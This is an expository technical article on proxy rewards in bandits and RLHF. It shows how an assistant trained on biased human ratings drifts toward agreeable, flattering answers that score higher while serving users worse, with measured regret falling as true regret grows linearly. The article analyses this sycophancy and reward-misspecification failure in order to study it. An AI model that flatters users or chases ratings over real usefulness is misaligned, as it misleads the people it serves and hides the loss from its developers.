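# Learning from Proxy Rewards: Vanishing Regret on the Measured Signal, Linear Regret on the True Reward

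## What regret measures, and how the measured reward differs from the true reward

A proxy reward is a measurable signal that a learning system maximises in place of what its designer wants. For example, developers of a chat assistant want accurate and useful answers, but they can't measure usefulness directly, so they collect human ratings and train the assistant to raise those. Theorists measure the effect of this substitution using *regret*, the total reward a learner loses by not making the best choice every time. The idea comes from bandit problems, the simplest mathematical model of learning by trial and error.

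### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit problem is named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a learner has K actions and T rounds. In each round it picks one action and receives a random reward whose distribution depends only on that action. It doesn't observe the rewards the other actions would have given. It therefore has to spend some rounds exploring, at the risk of a poor reward, and the rest exploiting what it has learned.

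Take an assistant that can answer in two styles. A *direct* answer points out the user's mistakes, and an *agreeable* answer goes along with them. In each round a user asks something, the assistant picks a style, and a rater scores the answer from 1 to 5. Write m(a) for the long-run average rating of action a, and suppose that m is 4.2 for agreeable answers and 3.9 for direct ones. For the moment, let the rating be all that anyone cares about. If aₜ is the action in round t, regret over T rounds is

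R(T) = T · max m(a) − [m(a₁) + m(a₂) + … + m(a_T)]

An assistant that gives 100 direct answers in 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100 × 0.3 = 30 rating points. The formula uses long-run averages, so a lucky 5 for one direct answer does not change the regret from that answer. Regret is still random because the assistant's choices depend on the random ratings it has seen, so most theorems bound expected regret.

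### Why the growth rate matters

Total regret never falls, because each round adds zero or a positive amount. It grows more slowly for a good learner than for a bad one. The table gives the total for three growth rates, with the average per round in brackets.

| Rounds T | Regret = ln T | Regret = √T | Regret = 0.3 × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 (0.046) | 10 (0.1) | 30 (0.3) |
| 10,000 | 9.2 (0.0009) | 100 (0.01) | 3,000 (0.3) |
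| 1,000,000 | 13.8 (0.00001) | 1,000 (0.001) | 300,000 (0.3) |

Logarithmic and square-root regret are both *sublinear*, meaning the total keeps rising but the average loss per round goes to zero. An algorithm with sublinear regret is called a *no-regret learner*, which is slightly misleading because only the average goes to zero. The right-hand column shows *linear* regret, for an assistant that always gives direct answers. Its average loss per round is the same after a million rounds as after a hundred.

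Linear regret can also be mild, so its slope matters. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) points out that a learner that keeps exploring at a constant rate also has linear regret. If the assistant picks a style at random in one round out of ten, it gives a direct answer about one time in twenty and loses an average of 0.015 points per answer for as long as it runs.

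Auer and colleagues also gave a simple no-regret algorithm, UCB1. It scores each action by adding an uncertainty margin, √(2 ln t / n), to the action's average reward so far, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that action. It then plays the action with the highest score. UCB1 retries an action either because its average reward is high or because the learner has tried it too few times to rule it out.

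For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 plays each inferior action at most 8 ln T / g² + 4.3 times on average in T rounds, where g is the gap between that action and the best one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant's gap of 0.3 rating points becomes 0.075. Over a million rounds, the bound allows about 19,650 direct answers, an average loss of about 0.006 rating points per answer. Over 10,000 rounds, it allows about 13,100 direct answers, which is more than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The smaller the gap, the more rounds are needed before the bound becomes useful. UCB1 also has a regret bound of order √(KT log T) that holds whatever the gaps are. Slivkins shows that little improvement on this is possible, because every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some bandit problem.

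### Two rewards, two regrets

All of this treats the observed reward as the goal. For the stylised news site in Slivkins's textbook that is fair enough, since the site wants clicks and sees clicks. The developers of the assistant want something they do not see. Write v(a) for the *true reward* of action a, here the usefulness of the answer to the user on the same scale from 1 to 5, and call m(a) the *measured reward*. Suppose the numbers are these:

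| Style | Measured reward m | True reward v | Difference m − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.9 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Agreeable | 4.2 | 3.8 | +0.4 |

Raters mark direct answers down, perhaps because people dislike being corrected, and mark agreeable answers up. Let â be the action with the highest measured reward and a* the action with the highest true reward. There is a *mismatch* when â does not have the highest true reward, as here. Two numbers describe its size. The *measured gap* δ is the measured reward of â minus that of the second-best action by that measure, here 4.2 − 3.9 = 0.3. The *true loss per round* Δ is v(a*) − v(â), here 4.4 − 3.8 = 0.6.

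Each reward has its own regret:

Measured regret: Rₘ(T) = the sum over all rounds of m(â) − m(aₜ)

True regret: Rᵥ(T) = the sum over all rounds of v(a*) − v(aₜ)

The assistant that gave 100 direct and 900 agreeable answers has a measured regret of 30 points and a true regret of 900 × 0.6 = 540. If it gave only 50 direct answers out of 1,000, its measured regret would drop to 15, but its true regret would rise to 570. The theorem that links the two regrets states this trade-off exactly for every no-regret learner.

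The developers can log ratings, estimate m for each style and plot the average rating over time. An assistant that begins with an even mix of styles has an average rating of 4.05, which rises towards 4.2 as it learns. Over the same period, the average usefulness of its answers falls from 4.1 to 3.8. The developers can't see this decline in their plots because the log doesn't record v. Unless they run an audit, which is an occasional observation of the true reward that does not depend on the raters, they have every reason to report success.

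Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) base their analysis in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* on this separation between measured and true reward. They argue that standard reinforcement learning treats the feedback signal as the ground truth as a matter of dogma, and they define a model in which the learner never observes the true reward during training. They could still plot true regret in their simulations because they had written the true reward themselves, but a company with live users can't do this.

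Partial monitoring is a branch of bandit theory for learners that cannot see their own reward, so it treats feedback and reward as separate quantities. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) surveys and extends this work. In apple tasting, a standard example, a seller can find out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it, which makes it unsellable. Such games range from trivial to what the literature calls hopeless, depending on how much the feedback reveals about the reward. The learner in partial monitoring knows in advance how feedback and reward relate, whereas developers who work from human ratings don't know the rule that turns usefulness into a score.

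### Random error and bias

A rating can miss the true reward in two ways, and only one of them goes away with more data. Ghasemi and Crowley write the score that rater i gives to action a as

score = v(a) + bᵢ(a) + ε

Here ε is random error that averages to zero, such as when a rater is tired, misreads a line, or feels generous. The term bᵢ(a) is *bias*, the part of the error that stays when the same person repeatedly rates the same kind of answer. The average rating converges to m(a) = v(a) + b(a), where b(a) is the average bias across the raters, shown in the last column of the table above.

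Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of n independent scores then has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 ratings and 0.01 after 10,000. For direct answers, that average converges to 3.9, and the true value of 4.4 ends up far outside the error bars. More data even does some harm, because it makes the learner less likely to lean towards the truly better style by chance. Direct answers, which are truly better, have the higher average about one time in four after ten ratings of each style, but less than 2% of the time after a hundred of each.

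Bias in the ratings affects the learner's choices only if it differs between actions. If raters added half a point to every rating, the styles would keep the same ranking and the learner would choose as before. Opposite biases can also cancel across raters, as when one is harsh on direct answers and another is lenient, even though neither bias fades over time.

### Contexts

The best style surely depends on the question. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees a context x before it acts, such as the user's location or the text of the request. It looks for a good *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each context, rather than a single good action. Both rewards become functions of context and action, m(x, a) and v(x, a), and regret compares each choice with the best action in that context. Formulas without an x refer to a single context or to averages over all contexts.

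Suppose half of all questions contain a mistake and half do not:

| Context | Style | Measured reward m | True reward v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question contains a mistake | Direct | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Question contains a mistake | Agreeable | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Question is sound | Direct | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Question is sound | Agreeable | 4.4 | 4.5 |

These figures average out to the earlier ones. Agreeable answers have the higher rating in both contexts, so a learner that follows the ratings gives agreeable answers everywhere. This is the right choice on sound questions, but it loses 1.6 points on each question with a mistake. The average loss is 0.8 per round against the best policy, compared with 0.6 against the best single style. A mismatch between the measured and true rewards may occur in only one kind of situation, and averages over all users can understate it.

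### How human judgements become a training signal

Developers of large language models mostly obtain the measured reward indirectly, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the method into reward modelling and fine-tuning. Annotators see a query with two candidate answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, which predicts how people would score an answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which a judge prefers an answer with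 score s₁ to one with score s₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Fine-tuning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

In bandit terms, the query is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the reward model's score is the measured reward. Fitting the reward model preserves bias in the annotators' choices. If annotators choose the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons, the best fit scores it higher than the alternative by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether they chose it for its content or for its flattery. More comparisons from the same population only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. This holds whether developers collect all the comparisons beforehand or keep collecting them as the model changes. The scores have no natural zero, since the fit depends only on differences between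 them, and a difference in score is not in the same units as a difference in usefulness.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls estimating at the Bank of England around 1970 how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates, and finding that the relationship looked stable. The Bank took this as one argument that interest rates could steer the money supply without direct limits on bank lending, and a new policy dropped the limits in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. Broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the relationship implied. Goodhart attributes much of this growth to banks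 competing hard for deposits under the new rules. The relationship for a narrower measure of money held up.

He saw a similar pattern abroad, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the indicator the central bank had chosen. He made the point in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later.

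In Goodhart's case, the policy changed how banks behaved, and the old relationship no longer held. The assistant's raters, by contrast, have the same bias in the millionth round as in the first, and no user or rater is gaming anything. The learner settles on agreeable answers because they get the highest ratings, partly because of the raters' error.

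## Why success on the measured reward can mean a constant loss in every round

A no-regret learner ends up playing the action with the highest measured reward in almost every round. If another action has a higher true reward, the learner loses the difference in true reward each time. Ghasemi and Crowley prove this in the first proposition of their paper and call the effect *objective decoupling*.

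### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a learner has finitely many actions and one of them, â, leads all the others on measured reward by at least the measured gap δ. If a different action a* is truly best, so that â has a true loss per round of Δ > 0, then for every learner

Rᵥ(T) ≥ Δ × (T − Rₘ(T)/δ)

To prove it, let N be the number of rounds in which the learner plays something other than â. Each of these rounds adds at least δ to measured regret and no round reduces it, so N is at most Rₘ(T)/δ. In each of the other T − N rounds, the learner plays â, which adds Δ to true regret. No round reduces true regret, because no action has a higher true reward than a*. True regret is therefore at least Δ × (T − N), which is at least Δ × (T − Rₘ(T)/δ).

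For a no-regret learner, Rₘ(T)/T goes to zero, so the share of rounds spent away from â also goes to zero and the true loss per round converges to Δ. The inequality holds for every run, and averaging both sides gives the same inequality for expected regret.

Ghasemi and Crowley write the bound as T × Δ minus a term of order √(T ln T), which comes from the worst-case guarantee for algorithms like UCB1. For a learner with logarithmic measured regret, the subtracted term shrinks to order ln T. The order notation omits a factor of Δ/δ, so the subtracted term can be large when the top two ratings are close.

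### A worked example

Suppose two ways of answering the same question, P and Q, are truly worth 4.2 and 4.0 points. Nine raters in ten score both accurately. The tenth gives P a 2 and Q a 5, perhaps because P contradicts something they believe.

| Answer | True reward | Score from biased raters | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.2 | 2 | 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.98 |
| Q | 4.0 | 5 | 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.10 |

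Q's average rating is higher than P's by δ = 0.12, but its average true reward is lower by Δ = 0.20. Suppose a learner runs for 10,000 rounds and has a measured regret of 60. It has played P at most 60/0.12 = 500 times, so it has played Q at least 9,500 times, and its true regret is at least 9,500 × 0.20 = 1,900.

A learner that tossed a coin in every round would have done better by its users:

| | Coin toss | Learner |
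|---|---|---|
| Average measured reward | 4.04 | 4.09 |
| Average true reward | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| Measured regret | 600 | 60 |
| True regret | 1,000 | 1,900 |

Learning cut measured regret to a tenth and nearly doubled true regret. Because there are only two actions, rating gains and true reward losses occur in a fixed ratio. Every round that moves from P to Q gains 0.12 points of rating and loses 0.20 points of true reward, a loss of about 1.67 points of true reward for each rating point gained.

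With more than two actions, it matters which gap δ stands for. In their main text, Ghasemi and Crowley define it as the winning action's lead over the truly best one, but in their proof they divide by the winning action's smallest lead over any other action. Only the definition used in the proof is correct. For example, a third answer R could be truly as good as P and have an average rating of 4.09. A learner that played R 6,000 times and Q 4,000 times would again have a measured regret of 60, but its true regret would be only 800. Dividing by Q's lead over P gives a lower limit of 1,900 on true regret, which is too high. Dividing by Q's lead over R, which is 0.01, gives 800.

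Developers often stop training and release one fixed policy. Regret still matters then, because regret guarantees convert under suitable conditions into guarantees about the learned policy, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. In the example with two answers, if developers picked one of the 10,000 rounds at random and released the answer the learner chose in that round, they would release Q with a probability of at least 95%.

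### Why a better learner reaches the loss sooner

The correction term Rₘ(T)/δ counts rounds in which the learner is still trying other actions. A better learner needs fewer of them. For two actions, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, worked out how UCB1 and its variants divide their rounds when the gap is small. If g is the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, the share λ of rounds that go to the action with the higher measured reward approaches the solution of

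1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = g × √(T / (ρ ln T))

Here ρ sets how much the algorithm explores. UCB1 uses ρ = 2, and a lower value means less exploration. The 0.12 points between Q and P become g = 0.03, which gives these approximate figures:

| Rounds T | Share of Q, ρ = 2 | True loss per round | Share of Q, ρ = 1.1 | True loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 72% | 0.143 | 77% | 0.154 |
| 100,000 | 89% | 0.178 | 93% | 0.185 |
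| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.196 | 99% | 0.197 |

The formula gives a limit for long runs, and Kalvit and Zeevi warn that convergence is very slow, so real runs will scatter around these values. Still, the variant that explores less has lower measured regret at every horizon and higher true regret. By this formula, UCB1 would have a measured regret of about 340 and a true regret of about 1,430 after 10,000 rounds, while the learner with a measured regret of 60 had a true regret of 1,900.

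An algorithm could play Q in every round without looking at the ratings. Slivkins uses a fixed choice like this to show that even a crude algorithm has zero regret on problems where its choice happens to be best. Here it would have zero measured regret and lose the full 0.20 in every round. Learners that do well across all bandit problems can't play Q every time, because their measured regret has to grow at least like ln T. They still return to P occasionally, but too rarely to help users much.

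This does not make poor learning a remedy. The coin toss beats the learner because P happens to be better than Q. If the ratings were accurate, the coin toss would still pick the worse option in about half the rounds.

### When the highest-rated action is the right one

Bias doesn't always lead to linear regret. Suppose â is also truly best, and let D be the largest true loss that any action can cause in one round. The learner leaves â at most Rₘ(T)/δ times and loses at most D each time, so

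Rᵥ(T) ≤ D × Rₘ(T)/δ

True regret is then sublinear whenever measured regret is. If only 5% of the raters were biased, P would average 4.09 and Q 4.05. P's average would still be 0.11 too low, but it would be higher than Q's. With a measured regret of 60, the learner could have chosen Q in at most 60/0.04 = 1,500 rounds, for a true regret of at most 300. The average loss per round would go to zero as the learner continued.

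If there are finitely many actions and only one has the highest measured reward, a no-regret learner's true regret is therefore sublinear when that action also has the highest true reward, and grows by Δ per round when it doesn't. The accuracy of the ratings matters only if it changes whether the action with the highest measured reward is the right one.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models human ratings in the benign case, where the average rating is a strictly increasing function of the true reward. In its main example, an action with a true reward of r between 0 and 1 has an average rating of r². A true reward of 0.5 becomes an average rating of 0.25, but a better action always has a higher average rating. Such a distortion can still slow learning. True rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 become average ratings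 of 0.04 and 0.01, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and the learner needs many more rounds to tell the two actions apart.

### How much bias it takes

Since a mean rating converges to v(a) + b(a), the true reward plus the average bias, an inferior action â beats the truly best action a* exactly when

b(â) − b(a*) > v(a*) − v(â)

An inferior action has a higher measured reward than the truly best one only when its average bias minus the best action's average bias exceeds the true gap between them. In the example, the biased tenth of the raters overrate Q by 1 point and underrate P by 2.2, so the average bias is +0.10 for Q and −0.22 for P. The difference of 0.32 exceeds the true gap of 0.20, so Q leads by 0.12 in the ratings. With more than two actions and a single truly best one, one inferior action that meets this condition is enough to produce a mismatch.

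Checking only whether the bias on the chosen action exceeds the true gap can give the wrong answer in both directions. If every rater added half a point to every answer, the bias on Q would be 0.5, well above the true gap of 0.20, yet P would still rank first. Ji and colleagues treat such a constant shift as trivial because it leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example with the biased tenth, the bias on Q is only 0.10, below the true gap, but Q wins because the raters also mark P down. An auditor who examined only the ratings of Q would miss about two thirds of the bias that puts Q ahead.

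### Ties

The theorem assumes that only one action has the highest measured reward. If several actions tie, the outcome depends on their true rewards. If they all have lower true reward than a*, the theorem still holds, with δ as the gap in measured reward between the tied actions and the next-best action, and Δ as the smallest true loss among the tied actions. If they all have the highest true reward, true regret is sublinear.

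A tie can also include both truly best and inferior actions, in which case measured regret doesn't determine the true loss. If exactly one rater in sixteen were biased, P and Q would both average 4.0625. Every learner would then have zero measured regret, but its true loss could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20 per round.

When actions tie on the measured reward, the loss depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that UCB, with enough exploration, eventually divides its rounds evenly among tied actions, which would mean an average loss of 0.10 points per answer. Thompson sampling, another standard method, draws a plausible mean for each action from a probability distribution based on the rewards so far, then plays the action with the highest draw. When Kalvit and Zeevi simulated it 20,000 times with two identical actions and 10,000 rounds per run, the share of rounds that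 went to one of the actions ranged from almost none to almost all. Two companies could therefore run the same Thompson sampling code on the same tied ratings, and one might lose almost nothing while the other lost nearly 0.20 points per answer.

### When there is no gap

Dividing by δ makes sense only if there is a positive gap between the best and second-best actions. With infinitely many actions, there may be no such gap. A language model has a finite number of answers up to any given length, but so many that the gap between the top two is likely to be tiny, which would make the bound useless in practice.

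The proof survives if a tolerance ε replaces the gap. Call an action nearly measured-best if its measured reward lies within ε of the maximum, and let Δ(ε) be the smallest true loss among all such actions. Every other action costs more than ε in measured regret, so the learner plays those at most Rₘ(T)/ε times, and

Rᵥ(T) ≥ Δ(ε) × (T − Rₘ(T)/ε)

True regret is linear if Δ(ε) is above zero for some tolerance, however small.

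Suppose the assistant's tone is a dial s that runs from 0, entirely direct, to 1, entirely agreeable. Let the measured reward be 4.2 − (s − 0.8)² and the true reward 4.4 − (s − 0.3)², so raters like 0.8 best but users are best served at 0.3. The settings with a measured reward within ε = 0.0225 of the maximum run from 0.65 to 0.95. Within this range, the true loss is smallest at 0.65, where it is 0.35² = 0.1225. A learner with a measured regret of 60 after 10,000 rounds has chosen settings outside this range in at most 2,667 rounds, so its true regret is at least 0.1225 × 7,333, or about 898. As the run gets longer, the same calculation works with ever smaller values of ε, and the loss per round approaches 0.25, the true loss at 0.8.

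With infinitely many actions, true regret need not grow linearly, even if the action with the highest measured reward is not truly the best. Suppose one answer has a measured reward of 4.2 and a true reward of 3.8, and an infinite series of other answers each has a true reward of 4.4, with the nth having a measured reward of 4.2 − 1/n. A learner that tries the series in order has a true regret of zero and a measured regret of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is only about 9.8 after 10,000 rounds. For any tolerance ε, some of these answers have measured rewards within ε of the maximum, so Δ(ε) is always zero and the bound is trivial. The example is artificial, but a large space of answers could contain something like it, and a learner that stops just short of the maximum measured reward could then do very well.

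### When only some contexts have a mismatch

In a contextual problem, let q be the share of contexts with a mismatch. Suppose the winner in each context leads by at least δ, and choosing it in a context with a mismatch costs at least Δ. About q × T rounds fall in those contexts, and the learner departs from the winner at most Rₘ(T)/δ times in total, so its expected true regret is at least

Δ × (q × T − Rₘ(T)/δ)

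In the long run, the loss per round equals the share of contexts with a mismatch times the average loss in those contexts. Halving that share halves the loss, but regret still grows linearly unless the share is zero.

For the assistant that gets mistaken questions half the time, q is 0.5, the loss on each mistaken question is 1.6 and δ is 0.3. If its measured regret over 10,000 questions is 150, it can have made at most 500 departures. Its true regret is therefore at least 1.6 × 4,500 = 7,200, or 0.72 per question, which is close to the long-run loss of 0.8.

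If only one question in fifty contains a mistake, there are about 200 such questions among 10,000. The 500 departures could in principle cover all of them, so the bound does not guarantee any loss. After a million questions with a measured regret of 1,500, it guarantees a loss of at least 1.6 × (20,000 − 5,000) = 24,000 points, which falls on the 2% of users who asked a mistaken question. An audit of the overall averages would still find no mismatch, because agreeable answers would have both a higher average rating than direct ones and a higher average true reward (4.47 against 4.11).

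### Ratings that change with the learner's choices

So far every action has had a fixed average rating. The proof counts losses round by round, so it still holds if the average ratings change over time, provided that a truly worse action leads the ratings by at least δ in every round. If the learner's own choices change the ratings, the outcome may depend on how it explores.

*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies this problem in hiring. People tend to overrate candidates who resemble them, and the people hired today help choose later hires. In the model, the average score of a group of candidates is its true value multiplied by a factor that rises with the group's share of past hires. If two groups have true values of 0.4 and 0.6 and the factor is the share itself, the weaker group looks better once it makes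 up more than 60% of past hires, because 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4. Each further hire from that group then increases its lead. The paper proves that UCB has linear true regret on a simple problem with two actions.

They also show that the damage is avoidable in this case. Their algorithm hires from each group in turn and drops a group only when its average score falls clearly behind. Over a long enough run, its true regret grows only like ln T, although it never observes a true value. Taking turns keeps the shares nearly equal, and at equal shares the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, which is the right order. The method relies on the same factor applying to every group. It would not help with P and Q, where the biased raters give the same scores whatever the learner has done before.

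### Linear regret from poor exploration

A learner can also have linear regret when the feedback ranks everything correctly, because it collects the wrong data. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) finds this in VPO, an algorithm that learns from human preferences while it runs. In each round, VPO draws two answers from its current policy and asks people which is better. It then refits its reward model, with a bonus that favours optimistic estimates, and updates the policy. People's choices follow the true reward under the Bradley–Terry model, so there is no mismatch between the feedback and the true reward.

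In Li and Yan's example, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. In the simplest version, VPO measures its uncertainty about each answer relative to the good one. If the good answer isn't in the first comparison, the uncertainty about how far the two poor answers are from it stays high. The optimistic bonus then pushes the policy towards the poor answers. After that, VPO mostly compares the poor answers with each other, which gives it no information about how either compares with the good one.

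The regret here includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, VPO loses at least half a point per round from the second round up to round e^(r/β)/2, where r is the top of the reward scale. The 4/9 is the chance that neither of two answers drawn at random from three is the good one. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, this period lasts about 11,000 rounds. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, Li and Yan cite a best value of β between 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.02, the period would last more than 10²¹ rounds.

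A different choice of comparisons solves the problem. Li and Yan's own algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures uncertainty relative to a policy that improves over time. For a bandit problem without prompts, they prove that its regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is sublinear and close to √T for small β. Comparing every new answer with one from a fixed reference policy works less well. A weak reference loses nearly every comparison, so the results give little information about which new answer is best.

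Other work on the same family of algorithms supports this conclusion. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses can fail to steer the learner towards answers it has rarely tried. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later algorithms avoid the exponential dependence on the reward scale by minimising regret in terms of preferences instead of rewards.

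For VPO, measured regret and true regret are the same, and both are linear. If its developers collected more comparisons that included the good answer, people would prefer that answer 73% of the time, which would reveal the error. By contrast, more ratings of P and Q would only confirm that Q has the higher average. So a developer who suspects a constant loss should first check whether the learner has tried the alternatives often enough, because if it has, better exploration won't help.

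### Is the theorem trivial?

A learner that maximises the wrong quantity ends up with the wrong action, and the theorem adds how large the loss is and what affects its timing. The loss approaches Δ per round however small the mistaken lead in the ratings is, and the size of that lead affects only how long the learner takes to get there. Users would eventually lose as much per round if Q led by 0.01 points as if it led by 1 point.

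The theorem covers every no-regret learner, so a more capable one would not eventually correct for a moderate amount of bias. A sublinear bound on measured regret, usually the proof that an algorithm works, here proves that it will settle on the wrong action. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that do something with the ratings other than maximise their average. Ghasemi and Crowley cite the proposition in an appendix as a reason why recovery is impossible when every rater is biased, but that claim concerns all algorithms and needs a separate argument.

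The theorem also doesn't show whether mismatches occur. Ghasemi and Crowley build them into their simulations, typically by making 80% of the evaluators biased. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that learning fails when bias flips the order of the expected ratings, but restrict themselves to models where this can't happen, arguing that a real person's bias shouldn't stop them from recognising the best action on average. That is an empirical claim, which can't be proved by algebra alone. It may also hold for most raters but not for their mean rating, as with P and Q, where nine raters in ten rank the answers correctly.

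A proxy can also fail when no raters are involved. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) compares algorithms for recommending 200 shows on the audio service Spotify. The goal is for listeners to make a habit of a show, and the full reward takes about 60 days to observe. One algorithm instead maximised a faster proxy, whether the listener returned to the show the day after discovering it. In ten simulations per algorithm, it was the only one whose regret on the long-term goal did not appear to be sublinear. An algorithm that waited for the full reward did about as badly for the first 60 days, but did better after that. Returning the next day, though a sensible sign of a habit, was apparently not a good enough one to identify the right shows.

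## How averaged ratings come to rank the wrong option first

Averaged ratings can rank the wrong option first for two reasons. Raters who want the same thing may misjudge which option provides it, or raters may want different things even when each of them judges accurately. Better information would correct the misjudgements, but raters would still disagree about what they want.

### Where rater bias comes from

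Flattery is the obvious source of bias, with raters favouring the assistant's agreeable answers. Ghasemi and Crowley define sycophantic raters a little differently, as those who favour whatever the system already tends to do. This bias would add to any option's early lead.

Low effort can also skew ratings. Checking an answer usually takes longer than reading it, so a rater in a hurry may reward confidence and neat formatting. A rater who clicks at random does less harm, because random scores have the same average for every answer and so shrink the measured gap without reversing it. Shortcuts that favour one kind of answer can put the worse answer ahead. In one of Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations, lazy raters give a hopping robot lower scores the faster it moves, so standing still looks best.

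Some raters also lack the expertise to tell a good answer from a bad one. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability σ, which multiplies the difference in true reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the better answer is worth one point more, a rater with σ = 2 picks it 88% of the time. A rater with σ = 0 picks it half the time, and one with σ = −2, perhaps someone with a firm misconception, picks it only 12% of the time. If 60% of raters have σ = 0.5 and 40% have σ = −2, the better answer wins only 42% of comparisons, even though most raters are more likely to pick it than the worse one.

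Comparisons alone don't show which raters are reliable, because the formula would give the same probabilities if every σ and every difference in true reward changed sign. Liu and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by fixing part of the reliability function in advance, which amounts to an assumption about whose judgement is sound.

### How small a biased minority can be

Suppose a share f of raters is biased and the others are accurate on average. Let b be the biased raters' bias on the worse option minus their bias on the better one. The biased group moves the difference between the two averages by f × b, so the worse option takes the lead when

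f × b > Δ, or f > Δ/b

where Δ is the true gap between the options. The table gives the share of biased raters above which the worse option leads.

| Bias b | True gap 0.1 | True gap 0.2 | True gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 50% | never |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5% |

A small minority of raters can reverse the order if their bias is strong, while a mild bias can leave it intact even if every rater has it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most biased rater possible gives the worse option a 5 and the better one a 1. If the true gap is 0.2, fewer than one such rater in twenty is enough to reverse the order. In the earlier example with answers P and Q, b was 3.2 and the threshold was one rater in sixteen.

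Biased raters are most likely to reverse a ranking when the options are close in quality. As a system improves, its candidate answers probably get closer, so the same few biased raters can decide more of the comparisons, though each wrong choice also does less harm.

### What a median protects against

Developers could replace the mean with the median, the middle score, which doesn't depend on how extreme the other scores are. If nine raters in ten give P 4.2 and Q 4.0, those are the medians, whatever scores the biased tenth give. Biased raters could change the medians only if they made up at least half of the group.

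Accurate raters don't all give the same score, however. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve around the true reward with a standard deviation of 1 point, ignoring the ends of the scale, while the biased tenth still score P low and Q high. P's median then falls to the 44th percentile of the accurate scores, which is 4.06, and Q's rises to the 56th percentile, which is 4.14, so Q is ahead again. About 7.4% of the raters must be biased to reverse the order of the medians, compared with 6.25% for the means.

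The median's remaining advantage is that the 7.4% doesn't depend on how extreme the biased scores are, but the median can miss small differences. If raters had to choose whole numbers from 1 to 5, both medians would probably be 4, and P and Q would tie.

If more than half of the raters share a strong bias, the median is likely to be a biased score. Ghasemi and Crowley's simulated learner failed with both the median and the mean when 80% of the raters were biased.

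### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is without an answer key. It starts by guessing the right answer to each question, usually by taking the majority's answer. It then estimates each rater's reliability from how often they match those answers, recomputes the answers with more weight on the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

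Suppose five raters compare pairs of answers. Three always make the same mistake and two are always right. The method starts by assuming that each rater is right 70% of the time.

| Pass | Probability assigned to the wrong choice | New reliability of the three | New reliability of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.986 | 0.014 |

From the second pass on, each vote by an accurate rater counts as evidence for the opposite choice. The votes would be the same if the three were always right and the two always wrong. Only the starting assumption that raters are usually right distinguishes the two readings, and here it leads to the wrong one.

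The method treats raters' errors as independent, so a minority who make the same errors can mislead it. Suppose four of ten raters always make the same wrong choice, while the other six are each independently right 70% of the time. The wrong choice wins an outright majority on 58% of questions. If ties are broken at random, the four match the majority 73% of the time and each of the other six only 52%, so the method gives the four more weight on its next pass.

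Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations are consistent with this. The Dawid–Skene method did very well with 20% biased raters, began to do worse at 40% and failed at 60%.

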